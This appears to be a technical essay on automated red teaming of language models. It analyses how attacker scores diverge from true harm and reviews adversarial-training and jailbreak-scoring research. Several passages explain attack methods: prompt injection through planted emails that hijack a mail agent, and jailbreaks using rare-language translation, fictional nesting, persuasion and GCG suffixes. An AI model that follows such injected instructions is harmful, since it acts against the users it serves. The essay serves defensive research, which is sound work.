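# Automated Red Teaming When Attacker and Defender Objectives Diverge

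## What automated red teaming is and whose objectives it involves

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With AI models, it means trying to make a model do what its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to build a weapon, leaking private data, or obeying a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page. At first, people did most of this work by hand, and many still do. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a dataset of 38,961 manual attacks.

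Automated red teaming uses a program, called the attacker, to write an attack, read the response and try again. The attacker is usually a second language model. The defender is the model under test, though the term also covers the developer who trains the model and decides to release it. The main advantage of automation is volume. OpenAI notes that automated methods easily produce more attacks than people can, but that they tend to repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that fail.

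### The pipeline

Systems differ in detail, but most of them run some version of this loop:

1. Someone picks a goal for the attack, for instance that an email assistant should forward a private document. A language model can do this too. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had one write goals in bulk, each with its own criterion for success.
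2. The attacker reads the goal and writes an input. In a jailbreak, the input is a user's message that tries to get round the model's refusals. In an indirect prompt injection, it is text planted in something the defender will read while it works, such as an email or a search result.
3. The defender responds, with text or with a series of actions.
4. A judge scores the response. The judge may be a classifier, a language model with a list of criteria, or a few lines of code that check whether a certain file left the machine.
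5. The score updates the attacker. With reinforcement learning, the usual method, attacks like the ones that scored well become more likely next time.
6. The developer retrains the defender on the attacks that worked, and the loop starts again against a harder target.

Write D for the defender, a for an attack, and S(a, D) for the score the judge gives to D's response. Training the attacker then means looking for the attacker A that maximises

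E_g [ S(A(g), D) ],

the average score over goals g. Steps 1 to 5 amount to a test. Step 6 makes the loop a form of training, and from there on a gap in the score can become a gap in the defender.

Automated red teaming dates to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which one language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Training the question-writing model with reinforcement learning raised the share of its questions that drew offensive answers from 3.7% to over 40%.

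Laboratories now run automated red teaming on models they sell. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker of the same name, built mainly for prompt injection. OpenAI trained it against many defenders at once, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. GPT-Red is allowed to alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and to test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. An attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. According to OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker found a working attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

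OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (the kind that arrive in the user's own message). Because GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from the same attacker, this figure is weak evidence of how it would handle others. Wallace and colleagues also replayed the attacks people had written for the competition, and GPT-5.6 withstood all of them after a human reader overruled the judge on one case. This is better evidence, though nobody had adapted those attacks to GPT-5.6.

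Anthropic has also moved toward automated red teaming. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company completed a goal it had set in February, to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that at least matches the hundreds of people in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks) combined. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, which Anthropic presented in November, as a system that uses the model Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards. A Chinese press report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives some of Anvil's results. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of reasoning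 information, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

### Four objectives

The loop involves four objectives, though it is easy to talk as if it had only two, the attacker's and the defender's, each the reverse of the other. The example of a shop that loses stock to thieves shows how the four differ.

A shop owner cares about all the harm theft does to her, including lost goods, broken locks and staff who quit. To test her guard, she hires someone to steal from the shop and pays him per item, because items are easy to count. The guard's bonus shrinks each time the tester steals an item or an honest customer complains about a bag search. Real thieves want things they can resell quickly without getting caught. The tester therefore steals chewing gum, while a thief takes whisky, and the guard learns to watch the gum shelf and to leave most bags alone to avoid complaints. The thief's gain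 also differs from the owner's loss. If he smashes a £900 cabinet to get a bottle he can sell for £20, she loses far more than £20.

The owner's total cost corresponds to the **true harm criterion, H**, the measure of damage that the defender wants to keep low. No developer can compute H for a language model, since it depends on what people do with a response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between an "oracle" criterion of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a policy, and the judge that stands in for it. Evaluators want to draw conclusions about the oracle criterion but have access only to the judge. H is broader than the oracle criterion, because two responses that break the same policy can do very different amounts of damage. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks,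 which would serve no purpose if counting them were enough.

The tester's item count corresponds to the **surrogate objective, S**, the computable score that the attacker maximises in place of H. For GPT-Red's jailbreaks, S is a rubric that measures how close a response comes to a maximally harmful answer. For its prompt injections, S depends on whether the attack stayed within the rules and achieved the stated goal. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model scores each response between 0 and 1 for being on topic and either harmful or detailed. A second score rewards the attacker's own message for coherence and keeping to the assigned strategy, so part of what the attacker maximises does not concern the defender's behaviour. This second score gives the attacker a signal to learn from early in training, when almost every attack fails, but it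 also takes S further from H.

The guard's bonus corresponds to the **training loss, L**, the quantity that the defender minimises in training. L usually contains S or something close to it, plus a penalty for needless refusals. A defender that only had to keep S low could refuse every request. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues mix harmless requests into the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them, so that in effect

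L = (average attack score on harmful requests) + (average unhelpfulness on harmless ones).

GPT-Red's opponents have to both resist the attack and finish their task. Wallace and colleagues call the two sides' rewards "typically asymmetric", although in their direct prompt injection exercises they often mirror each other.

Another set of objectives is the **aims of real adversaries**, the people or systems that would attack the released model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser whose built-in agent can read a user's mail and act on it. The post lists forwarded tax documents, money transfers and deleted files as possible results of an attack. But in its main example, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had asked for an out-of-office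 reply. This would do real harm, but probably few criminals would profit from it. OpenAI says it can also feed the loop with techniques it observes outside adversaries using. That should bring S closer to what real adversaries do, at least the ones OpenAI has noticed.

### Attack success rate

Most results in this field are reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of goals, that a judge marks as successful. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes the attempt-based version as typical and warns that usage varies. It varies even for a single system, GPT-Red. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues measure the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, while a chart in OpenAI's announcement of the system averages over all attempts.

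Repeated tries can greatly raise the success rate. If a single try works with probability p, at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 392 from a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 responses allowed per goal, and its rival scored 31% with one. They also sent a set of supposedly harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that makes responses highly random, and the success rate was 83%.

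The judge adds errors of its own. Let α be the true share of successes, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Anyone who ranked the models by these rates would wrongly call the one at 46% safer. Even with a perfect judge, the result would still be a count that gives the gum and the whisky equal weight.

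### Best responses and equilibria

Game theory provides terms for what happens when both sides adapt. In a version of the shop example without customer complaints, the guard stands by one shelf each day and a thief goes to one shelf. If they choose the same shelf, nothing goes missing. Otherwise, the owner loses the amount shown in the table.

| | Thief goes for the gum | Thief goes for the whisky |
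|---|---|---|
| **Guard by the gum** | £0 (0 items) | £60 (2 items) |
| **Guard by the whisky** | £10 (20 items) | £0 (0 items) |

If the thief wants only to cost the owner as many pounds as possible, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is doing. If the guard stands by the gum, the thief's best response is to go for the whisky. The guard's best response is then to move to the whisky, after which the thief does better with the gum, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. The stable strategies are random: the guard stands by the whisky with probability 6/7 each day, and the thief goes for it with probability 1/7. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. The owner then loses an average of about £8.57 a day.

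If the guard trains against the tester, who is paid per item, the numbers in brackets apply. At the equilibrium of that game, the guard stands by the gum ten days in eleven. This is the best he can do against the tester, who gets fewer than two items a day past him on average. But a thief who goes for the whisky every day would cost the owner about £54.55 a day, more than six times what she would lose with the guard placed properly.

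Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, treat red teaming as a game and look for an approximate Nash equilibrium. They argue that an attacker trained against a fixed defender ends up exploiting its own metric, and that this problem eases once the defender adapts too. That may be right about attackers that get stuck on one trick, but it does not help the shop, where both sides adapt perfectly and the whisky still gets stolen because they are optimizing the wrong score. A released model is worse off than the guard in one respect, because real adversaries can study it before choosing an attack, as the follower does in a Stackelberg game.

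A developer who runs the loop ends up with a list of successful attacks and a defender that has learned to resist them, and S shaped both. When S differs from H, what can she learn from the list about the harm she cares about, and how far can she trust the defender?

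## Why maximising a surrogate can miss the harm it stands for

Take a single defender D and hold it fixed. The attacker searches the attacks that the rules allow and returns the one with the highest score, a_S. Somewhere among the same attacks is a*, the one that does the most harm. The **shortfall** is the difference in harm between them:

shortfall = H(a*, D) − H(a_S, D).

The shortfall is the difference in harm between the worst possible attack and the one the attacker returns. It is zero if the attacker returns the worst attack or another just as bad. For example, a tester tries to take as many items as possible from a shop on a day when the guard is off sick. He takes 20 items of gum worth £10 in total when he could have taken two bottles of whisky worth £60 in total, so the shortfall is £50. More effort would not reduce it, because a tester who was better at maximising the number of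 items would be more certain to take the gum.

### When the score is never far off

Suppose the score never differs from the true harm by more than ε, whatever the attack. Three steps then limit the shortfall:

1. H(a*, D) ≤ S(a*, D) + ε, because the score underrates the worst attack by at most ε.
2. S(a*, D) ≤ S(a_S, D), because the attacker picked the highest score.
3. S(a_S, D) ≤ H(a_S, D) + ε, because the score overrates the chosen attack by at most ε.

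Together, these give H(a*, D) ≤ H(a_S, D) + 2ε, so the shortfall is at most 2ε. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and the judge is never off by more than 0.05, the attacker misses at most 0.1 of harm. No smaller bound holds in general. If the judge underrates an attack with harm 0.6 and overrates one with harm 0.5, each by 0.05, both score 0.55 and the attacker may return the milder one. If the attacker stops searching within δ of the top score, the shortfall is at most 2ε + δ.

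Overrating and underrating do not matter equally. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a sharper bound that holds for any objective and any proxy. Written for a fixed defender, it is

shortfall ≤ min_a { [H(a*) − H(a)] + [H(a) − S(a)] } + max_a { S(a) − H(a) }.

The first term is small if the judge gives a fair score to at least one attack that is nearly the worst. The second term is the largest amount by which the judge overrates any attack. A judge can therefore miss most harmful responses and still guide the attacker to a very bad one, but if it badly overrates one kind of harmless response, the whole search can be drawn to responses of that kind.

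### Why accuracy on average is not enough

Developers can't check a judge on every possible response, so they check it on a sample and report an average, such as how often it agrees with human raters. An average doesn't give the bound that a full check would, because a judge can do well on average and still be badly wrong about one response. For example, a judge's scores might equal the true harm on all but one of a million attacks, and the exception might be a harmless attack that it scores above all the others. The average error is then at most about a millionth of the scale, but an attacker that maximises the score returns the harmless attack every time. Maximising the score favours attacks whose harm the judge greatly overestimates, as well as attacks that do great harm.

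El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quantify this effect in a model where the measure equals the true goal plus an independent random error. They ask whether the measure still tracks the goal among the top scorers. They suggest that if the correlation over all candidates is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. An attacker that keeps the best of 392 responses, as in the jailbreak comparison described earlier, is selecting the top 0.26%.

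These figures assume unfavourable errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.99 is good enough for selection as strict as about two candidates in 100 billion. But if huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, as can happen with power-law distributions, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated at the top, and pushing the score higher makes the goal worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. It also describes a benign case, in which the correlation disappears among the top scores while the goal keeps improving, so a lost correlation does not prove that an attacker has stopped making progress towards the goal.

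A limited search offers some protection. If the attacker draws N attacks from a fixed source and keeps the one with the highest score, no attack becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the source. An average error of δ over the source can therefore grow to at most Nδ over the attacks kept. With δ at 0.01 and N at 392, this bound is 3.92, which guarantees nothing on a scale that ends at 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses the same kind of selection for language models that choose among their own answers using a learned reward score. The best achievable result depends on the score's mean squared error and on how well the source covers good answers, and keeping the highest-scoring answer can fall short of that result.

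A reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when it is optimized against. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) optimized against various learned reward models, using a "golden" reward model as the ground truth. Among pairs of learned and golden models with similar accuracy, the golden score barely dropped during optimization for some pairs and clearly declined for others.

### A score can be wrong and still work

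The shortfall is zero whenever every attack that maximises the score S also maximises the harm H, even if the two values are far apart. Suppose the shop owner pays her tester only for the whisky bottles he takes. His pay doesn't depend on the gum, the locks or the staff, but while the guard is away he takes the whisky, which is the most harm he can do.

The condition has to hold for the defender that the attacker actually faces. Once the guard is back by the whisky, the tester can earn nothing, so he has no reason to report that someone could take £10 worth of gum. A score that works against today's model may likewise stop working after a round of training. Real attackers also seldom find the highest-scoring attack, so attacks that score nearly as high need to be nearly as harmful.

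### Upper bounds for the defender, lower bounds for the attacker

Image classification is useful for studying this problem because H is easy to compute there. The attacker changes an image slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier outputs the wrong class. H is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. But H is hard to optimize because it is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no slope to guide a gradient-based search.

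Researchers therefore usually replace it with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the right class. In standard adversarial training, the attacker maximises this loss and the defender minimises it, which makes the game zero-sum. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that the substitution suits the defender but not the attacker.

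Their argument turns on the direction of a bound. When a classifier is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the right one, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. It follows that

error ≤ cross-entropy / ln 2.

(Robey and colleagues leave out the ln 2, but with natural logarithms the inequality needs it.) Minimising an upper bound is safe, because if the right-hand side falls to 0.1, the error rate is at most 0.1. But an attacker who maximises it can fail to cause any errors, because the right-hand side can grow without limit while the error rate stays at zero. The attacker needs a lower bound, which guarantees an error rate of at least 0.9 if it reaches 0.9. A lower bound can still be useless, since "at least zero" is always true, so an exact reformulation of the error is better where one exists.

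Robey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two possible outputs of a classifier. With ten classes and an offset of 0.01, they look like this:

| | Class 1 (right) | Class 2 | Classes 3 to 10 | Answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output A** | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 each | Right | 2.21 |
| **Output B** | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | Wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses A, where the classifier is unsure but correct, over B, where it is wrong. The shortfall is 1, the largest possible. With K classes, the loss can be as high as ln K for a correct answer and as low as ln 2 for a wrong one. For ten classes, you can't tell from a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 whether the attack worked.

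This range disappears when there are only two classes. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) uses a known equality for this case, which says that if a loss never rises as the classifier's margin in favour of the right class grows, the loss is highest where the margin is smallest. The attacker's problem therefore arises only with three or more classes.

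A second example from Robey and colleagues proves that one classifier could produce both outputs in the table within one attack budget, which the table alone does not prove. In this example, a three-class classifier gives a point (x₁, x₂) the scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁) and predicts the class with the highest score. The point (0, −1) belongs to the first class and gets the scores (1, 0, 0). The attacker may move it by up to 0.8.

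- To maximise cross-entropy, the attacker moves the point straight up to (0, −0.2). The scores become (0.2, 0, 0) and the loss is 0.97, but the answer is still right.
- If the attacker moves the point diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), the scores become (0.43, −0.57, 0.57). The answer is now wrong, though the loss is only 0.92.

Cross-entropy rewards the attacker for closing the gap to both wrong classes at once, when one of them needs to win.

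#### The negative margin

To fix this, Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the *negative margin*, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one:

M_θ(X, Y)_j = f_θ(X)_j − f_θ(X)_Y.

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, X for the image, Y for its correct class, j for a wrong class and f_θ(X)_j for the score of class j. Their Proposition 1 concerns the largest value that M can reach over all wrong classes and all perturbations η within the budget. If this value is positive, the perturbation that reaches it makes the classifier answer wrongly, because a positive M means that a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. If it is zero or less, no wrong class can score higher, so no perturbation within the budget causes an error.

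The negative margin is a poor estimate of the error, since it can be 0.1 or 100 for the same wrong answer. But every perturbation that maximises the negative margin also maximises the error, so the shortfall is zero. This works because anyone who knows the right class can check whether the answer is wrong. The developer of a language model cannot compute H, so she has no such reformulation readily available.

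Because the best wrong class can switch abruptly during the search, Robey and colleagues search for a perturbation for each wrong class separately and keep the one with the largest margin. They call this attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the result:

min_θ E[ ℓ(f_θ(X + η*), Y) ], where η* maximises max_{j≠Y} M_θ(X + η, Y)_j,

with ℓ for the cross-entropy. The two players now have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. It is a bilevel problem, with the attacker's optimization nested inside the defender's, and differentiating such problems brings difficulties of its own.

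It is easy to get the direction of a bound wrong. In an appendix, Robey and colleagues smooth the choice among wrong classes with the formula

(1/μ) ln Σ_{j≠Y} exp(μM_j),

where a larger μ means less smoothing. They call this a lower bound on the largest margin, but it is an upper bound, and can be too high by ln(K − 1)/μ. If μ is 1 and all classes share one perturbation, the formula ranks attacks exactly as cross-entropy does. Their smoothed algorithm escapes this because it still searches for a separate perturbation for each class.

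Robey and colleagues also overstate the case against standard training when they write that it "voids all guarantees" on robustness. If no perturbation within the budget can raise an image's cross-entropy to ln 2 (about 0.69), the right class always keeps more than half the probability, so every attack within the budget fails. A defender that minimises the worst cross-entropy is therefore minimising a valid upper bound on the worst error, provided that the attacker finds the maximum. BETA gives a tighter bound because it uses the loss at one particular attack, which cannot exceed the maximum. Neither bound limits the error rate until the average loss falls below ln 2. Their argument about the attacker is stronger, because another attack may still work when a cross-entropy attack fails.

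### What happened on real images

Robey and colleagues tested both halves of the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in small steps that raise the cross-entropy, and brings the image back within the allowed range whenever a step takes it outside. APGD refines PGD by adjusting the step size automatically.

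The table shows the percentage of test images that each defender still classified correctly under attack. The first number in each cell is for the best checkpoint, a saved version of the model that the researchers chose by its performance on held-out images. The second is for the last checkpoint, saved at the end of training. MART is a refinement of standard adversarial training. All three training methods used ten attack steps.

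| Training method | Under 10-step PGD | Under 10-step BETA | Under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PGD** | 46.74 → 39.90 | 43.64 → 40.21 | 44.36 → 42.62 |
| **MART** | 49.08 → 41.12 | 44.81 → 41.22 | 45.00 → 42.90 |
| **BETA** | 45.67 → 45.39 | 44.54 → 44.36 | 44.32 → 44.12 |

The first column shows *robust overfitting*, in which a defender's accuracy on new images under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. Standard training loses 6.84 points between the best and last checkpoints, while BETA training loses 0.28. The size of the drop depends heavily on the attack, and under APGD standard training loses only 1.74 points.

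Early stopping (keeping the best checkpoint) removes most of BETA's advantage. With early stopping, BETA training is about a point worse than PGD training under PGD, about a point better under BETA, and level with it under APGD. MART beats BETA training under all three attacks. BETA training with 20 attack steps does better than all of these, but the rival methods had only ten steps. BETA also needs much more compute, because with ten classes it runs nine searches for every image.

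The first row also gives a rough measure of the shortfall. Against the best checkpoint of the PGD-trained model, BETA finds 3.1 points more errors than PGD does with the same number of steps. Some of that gap arises because BETA runs nine searches instead of one. But PGD with 40 steps lowers the accuracy only to 45.91%, so maximising the surrogate for longer recovers little of the difference. Against the last checkpoint, PGD finds slightly more errors than BETA. The shortfall on real images is therefore modest, far smaller than the total failure in the ten-class example.

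BETA did well as a test of other people's defenders. Robey and colleagues ran it on nine top models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks often used as a reference. BETA ran about five times faster on average, but it was slightly weaker on every model, measuring accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack did. One of AutoAttack's components, a version of APGD that also targets one wrong class at a time, was slightly stronger than BETA on eight models and tied with it on the ninth. BETA's good results seem to come from targeting particular wrong classes, which, as Robey and colleagues acknowledge, earlier researchers had already found to give more accurate estimates of robustness.

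Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the poor surrogate, but their experiment does not establish the cause. Cross-entropy differs from classification error on both training and test images, so that difference alone does not explain why accuracy falls only on test images. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) considers another explanation, that the worst-case loss has sharp corners which make training unstable. Its method reduces robust overfitting by smoothing the loss, without giving the attacker a new objective.

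Later work offers limited support for treating the two players separately. In experiments in *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025), bilevel methods generally beat standard adversarial training and TRADES, another refinement of it. But these bilevel methods were different from BETA, so the result does not show that the negative margin caused the improvement. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also formulates adversarial training as a bilevel problem, but it still uses the old objective, cross-entropy, for both attacker and defender.

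### Which losses the defender can safely minimise

An upper bound limits the error, but the classifier that minimises the bound need not minimise the error. Statisticians call a surrogate loss *consistent* if the error always approaches its minimum when the loss does. *Calibration* is the same requirement applied to each input separately, and is usually easier to check. In ordinary two-class classification, many convex (bowl-shaped) losses have both properties, including the two-class version of cross-entropy, but they can lose them under attack.

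*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) showed that no convex loss is calibrated for adversarial error when the classifier is linear. If an input is about equally likely to belong to either class, a convex loss favours a score near zero, close to the boundary between the classes, where a small change to the input can change the prediction. In one of the paper's illustrations, 10.4% of inputs were close enough to the boundary to be vulnerable under a convex loss, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex one.

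Bao and colleagues also stated that calibration guarantees consistency. Awasthi and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample and showed that no continuous surrogate is consistent for linear classifiers on every data distribution. They also extended the result against convex losses to simple neural networks. In a corrigendum, Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement, kept their main results, and added that convex losses can be calibrated if no input is almost equally likely to belong to either class. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, showed that convex losses can also fail to be consistent.

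Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then found the exact condition for two classes when the classifier can be any function at all. Write φ(α) for the loss when the score in favour of the right class is α. The loss is consistent under attack if and only if

min_α [ ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ] < φ(0).

When both answers are equally likely, committing to one must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss can never satisfy this, because its average at α and −α is at least its value at zero.

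In their counterexample, the labels are coin tosses and the attacker can move any input to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, which is the best possible error rate. A second classifier gives every point a score just below zero, except for one point with a score just above it. The attacker can always move an input to a point where this classifier gives the wrong answer, so the error is 100%. But as the scores shrink toward zero, the convex loss approaches its minimum while the error stays at 100%.

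Such cases seem to be rare, and Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes them as atypical. If the data are spread out smoothly, a convex loss fails only when there are several essentially different best classifiers. Frank also bounds how fast the error falls as the surrogate loss falls. For the ρ-margin loss, which falls from 1 to 0 and then stays flat, the error exceeds its minimum by at most twice as much as the surrogate loss exceeds its own. Most of these results cover two classes, though *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves related bounds for more than two classes with a family of smooth adversarial losses.

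BETA does not solve this problem, since its defender still minimises cross-entropy. With two classes, maximising the negative margin produces the same attacks as maximising cross-entropy, so BETA training becomes standard adversarial training and the counterexample fully applies to it.

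## The surrogate objectives used against language models and how they fail

Attackers of language models usually maximise one of five scores instead of H: the likelihood of a compliant opening, the absence of a refusal, the output of a safety classifier, a gap in implicit rewards, or another language model's rating. In the formulas below, p_D(y | a) is the probability that the defender D gives response y to attack a.

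### The likelihood of a compliant opening

Attackers that search with gradients usually maximise the probability that the response starts in a particular way:

S(a, D) = log p_D(y₀ | a),

where y₀ is an opening in which the model agrees to help. The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of text to a request and changes it piece by piece to raise this score. The score is cheap, because the attacker can compute it without waiting for the defender to write a whole response, and it has a slope to follow.

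Scoring an attack by the probability that the model begins with a chosen opening can give a high score to an attack that produces no harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, that raised this probability above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. The score can also be low for a harmful response, since some models refuse in their first sentences and then give the harmful answer anyway.

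*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the score separates attacks that work from attacks that fail. On Vicuna-13b, an open model, a randomly chosen successful attack had a better score than a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But many of the attacks with the best scores, which are the ones an attacker picks, failed.

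The choice of opening also affects how often an attack succeeds. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) replaced only the openings that GCG aims for with ones selected to suit the defender, and GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 14% to 80%. A developer who tested with the old openings would have thought her model withstood 86% of the attacks.

### The absence of a refusal

A simpler score looks for phrases that models use when they refuse:

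S(a, D) = 1 if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, and 0 otherwise.

Under this score, any response that is not a recognisable refusal counts as a success, including gibberish. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared it with two other judges. They ran eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each. One of the other judges was a classifier trained on human preferences. The other was the language model Qwen3-30B, following the scoring instructions from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a benchmark that scores how useful a response would be to someone who wanted to do harm. Its formula is

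score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. The table shows the results for three of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation into a rarely used language** | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
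| **Nested fictional scenes** | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| **Persuasion** | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The first and last columns rank the attacks in opposite orders. The translation attack translates the request into a language the model has seen little of, then translates the response back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 selected responses from Vicuna to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request. Nobody has checked how accurately Qwen3-30B judges these responses, so the 2.7% may be wrong, but the reading confirms that much of the 96% came from responses that didn't answer the request.

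They also sent the requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. Every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase. Qwen3-30B classified at least one response as harmful for 50% of the requests, compared with about 42% in an informal reading. The phrase list therefore exaggerated a real weakness, which trying each request only once would have mostly missed.

#### Answers that comply but do not help

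Some responses attempt the task but give an attacker little of use. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks relative to human ratings. It suggests this is because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss using questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. Researchers first make a model refuse these questions, then jailbreak it and check its answers. If U₀ is the share the model got right before it learned to refuse, and U is the share it gets right when a jailbreak succeeds, then

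jailbreak tax = (U₀ − U)/U₀.

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% under a jailbreak has a tax of one third. This tax matters for an attacker's score. A jailbreak that always succeeds but carries a 90% tax would have twice the success rate of one that succeeds half the time with no tax, but would produce only a fifth as many correct answers.

The StrongREJECT formula doesn't fully solve this problem, because a specific and convincing answer can be wrong. Checking the answer to a dangerous question takes an expert, and sometimes a laboratory.

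### A safety classifier's score

Perez and colleagues trained their attacker on a classifier's score:

S(a, D) = the average of c(y) over the defender's responses,

where c(y) is the classifier's estimate that the text y is offensive or unsafe. A classifier responds to how a text sounds, so it may score a crude insult above a calm and accurate set of instructions. It also ignores what the attacker was asked to achieve, which leads to a second problem.

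Training maximises the average score S over goals g. If S does not depend on g, and one attack scores higher than all others, sending that attack for every goal is the best solution to the problem the developer set.

Beutel and colleagues measured this collapse in 2024, using attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They trained each type of attacker three times and had it write ten attacks for each of 654 goals it had not seen. They calculated diversity from the similarity of the attacks' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), and a score of 0 means the attacks are all alike. Style diversity excludes differences that come from the goals.

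| What the attacker was rewarded for | Diversity | Style diversity | Success by classifier | Success at the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier score only** | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| **Classifier score and novelty** | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| **Goal criterion added** | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| **Goal criterion and multi-step training** | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The attacker in the first row broke the defender almost every time, using nearly the same attack, but never achieved its assigned goal.

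Their remedy starts by separating the choice of goals from the writing of attacks. Each goal comes with its own *rule-based reward*, for which a language model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the response meets that goal's criterion. The reward is the probability it gives to "yes". A further reward keeps the attack close to an example written for the goal. In *multi-step reinforcement learning*, the attacker then writes several attacks in a row for the same goal, and every attack after the first earns

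R_div = 1 − (its similarity in style to the most similar earlier attack).

Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards for success, closeness to the example, diversity and brevity, so the attacker has to score well on all of them. They included brevity because the attacker had been raising its diversity reward by padding attacks with arbitrary text.

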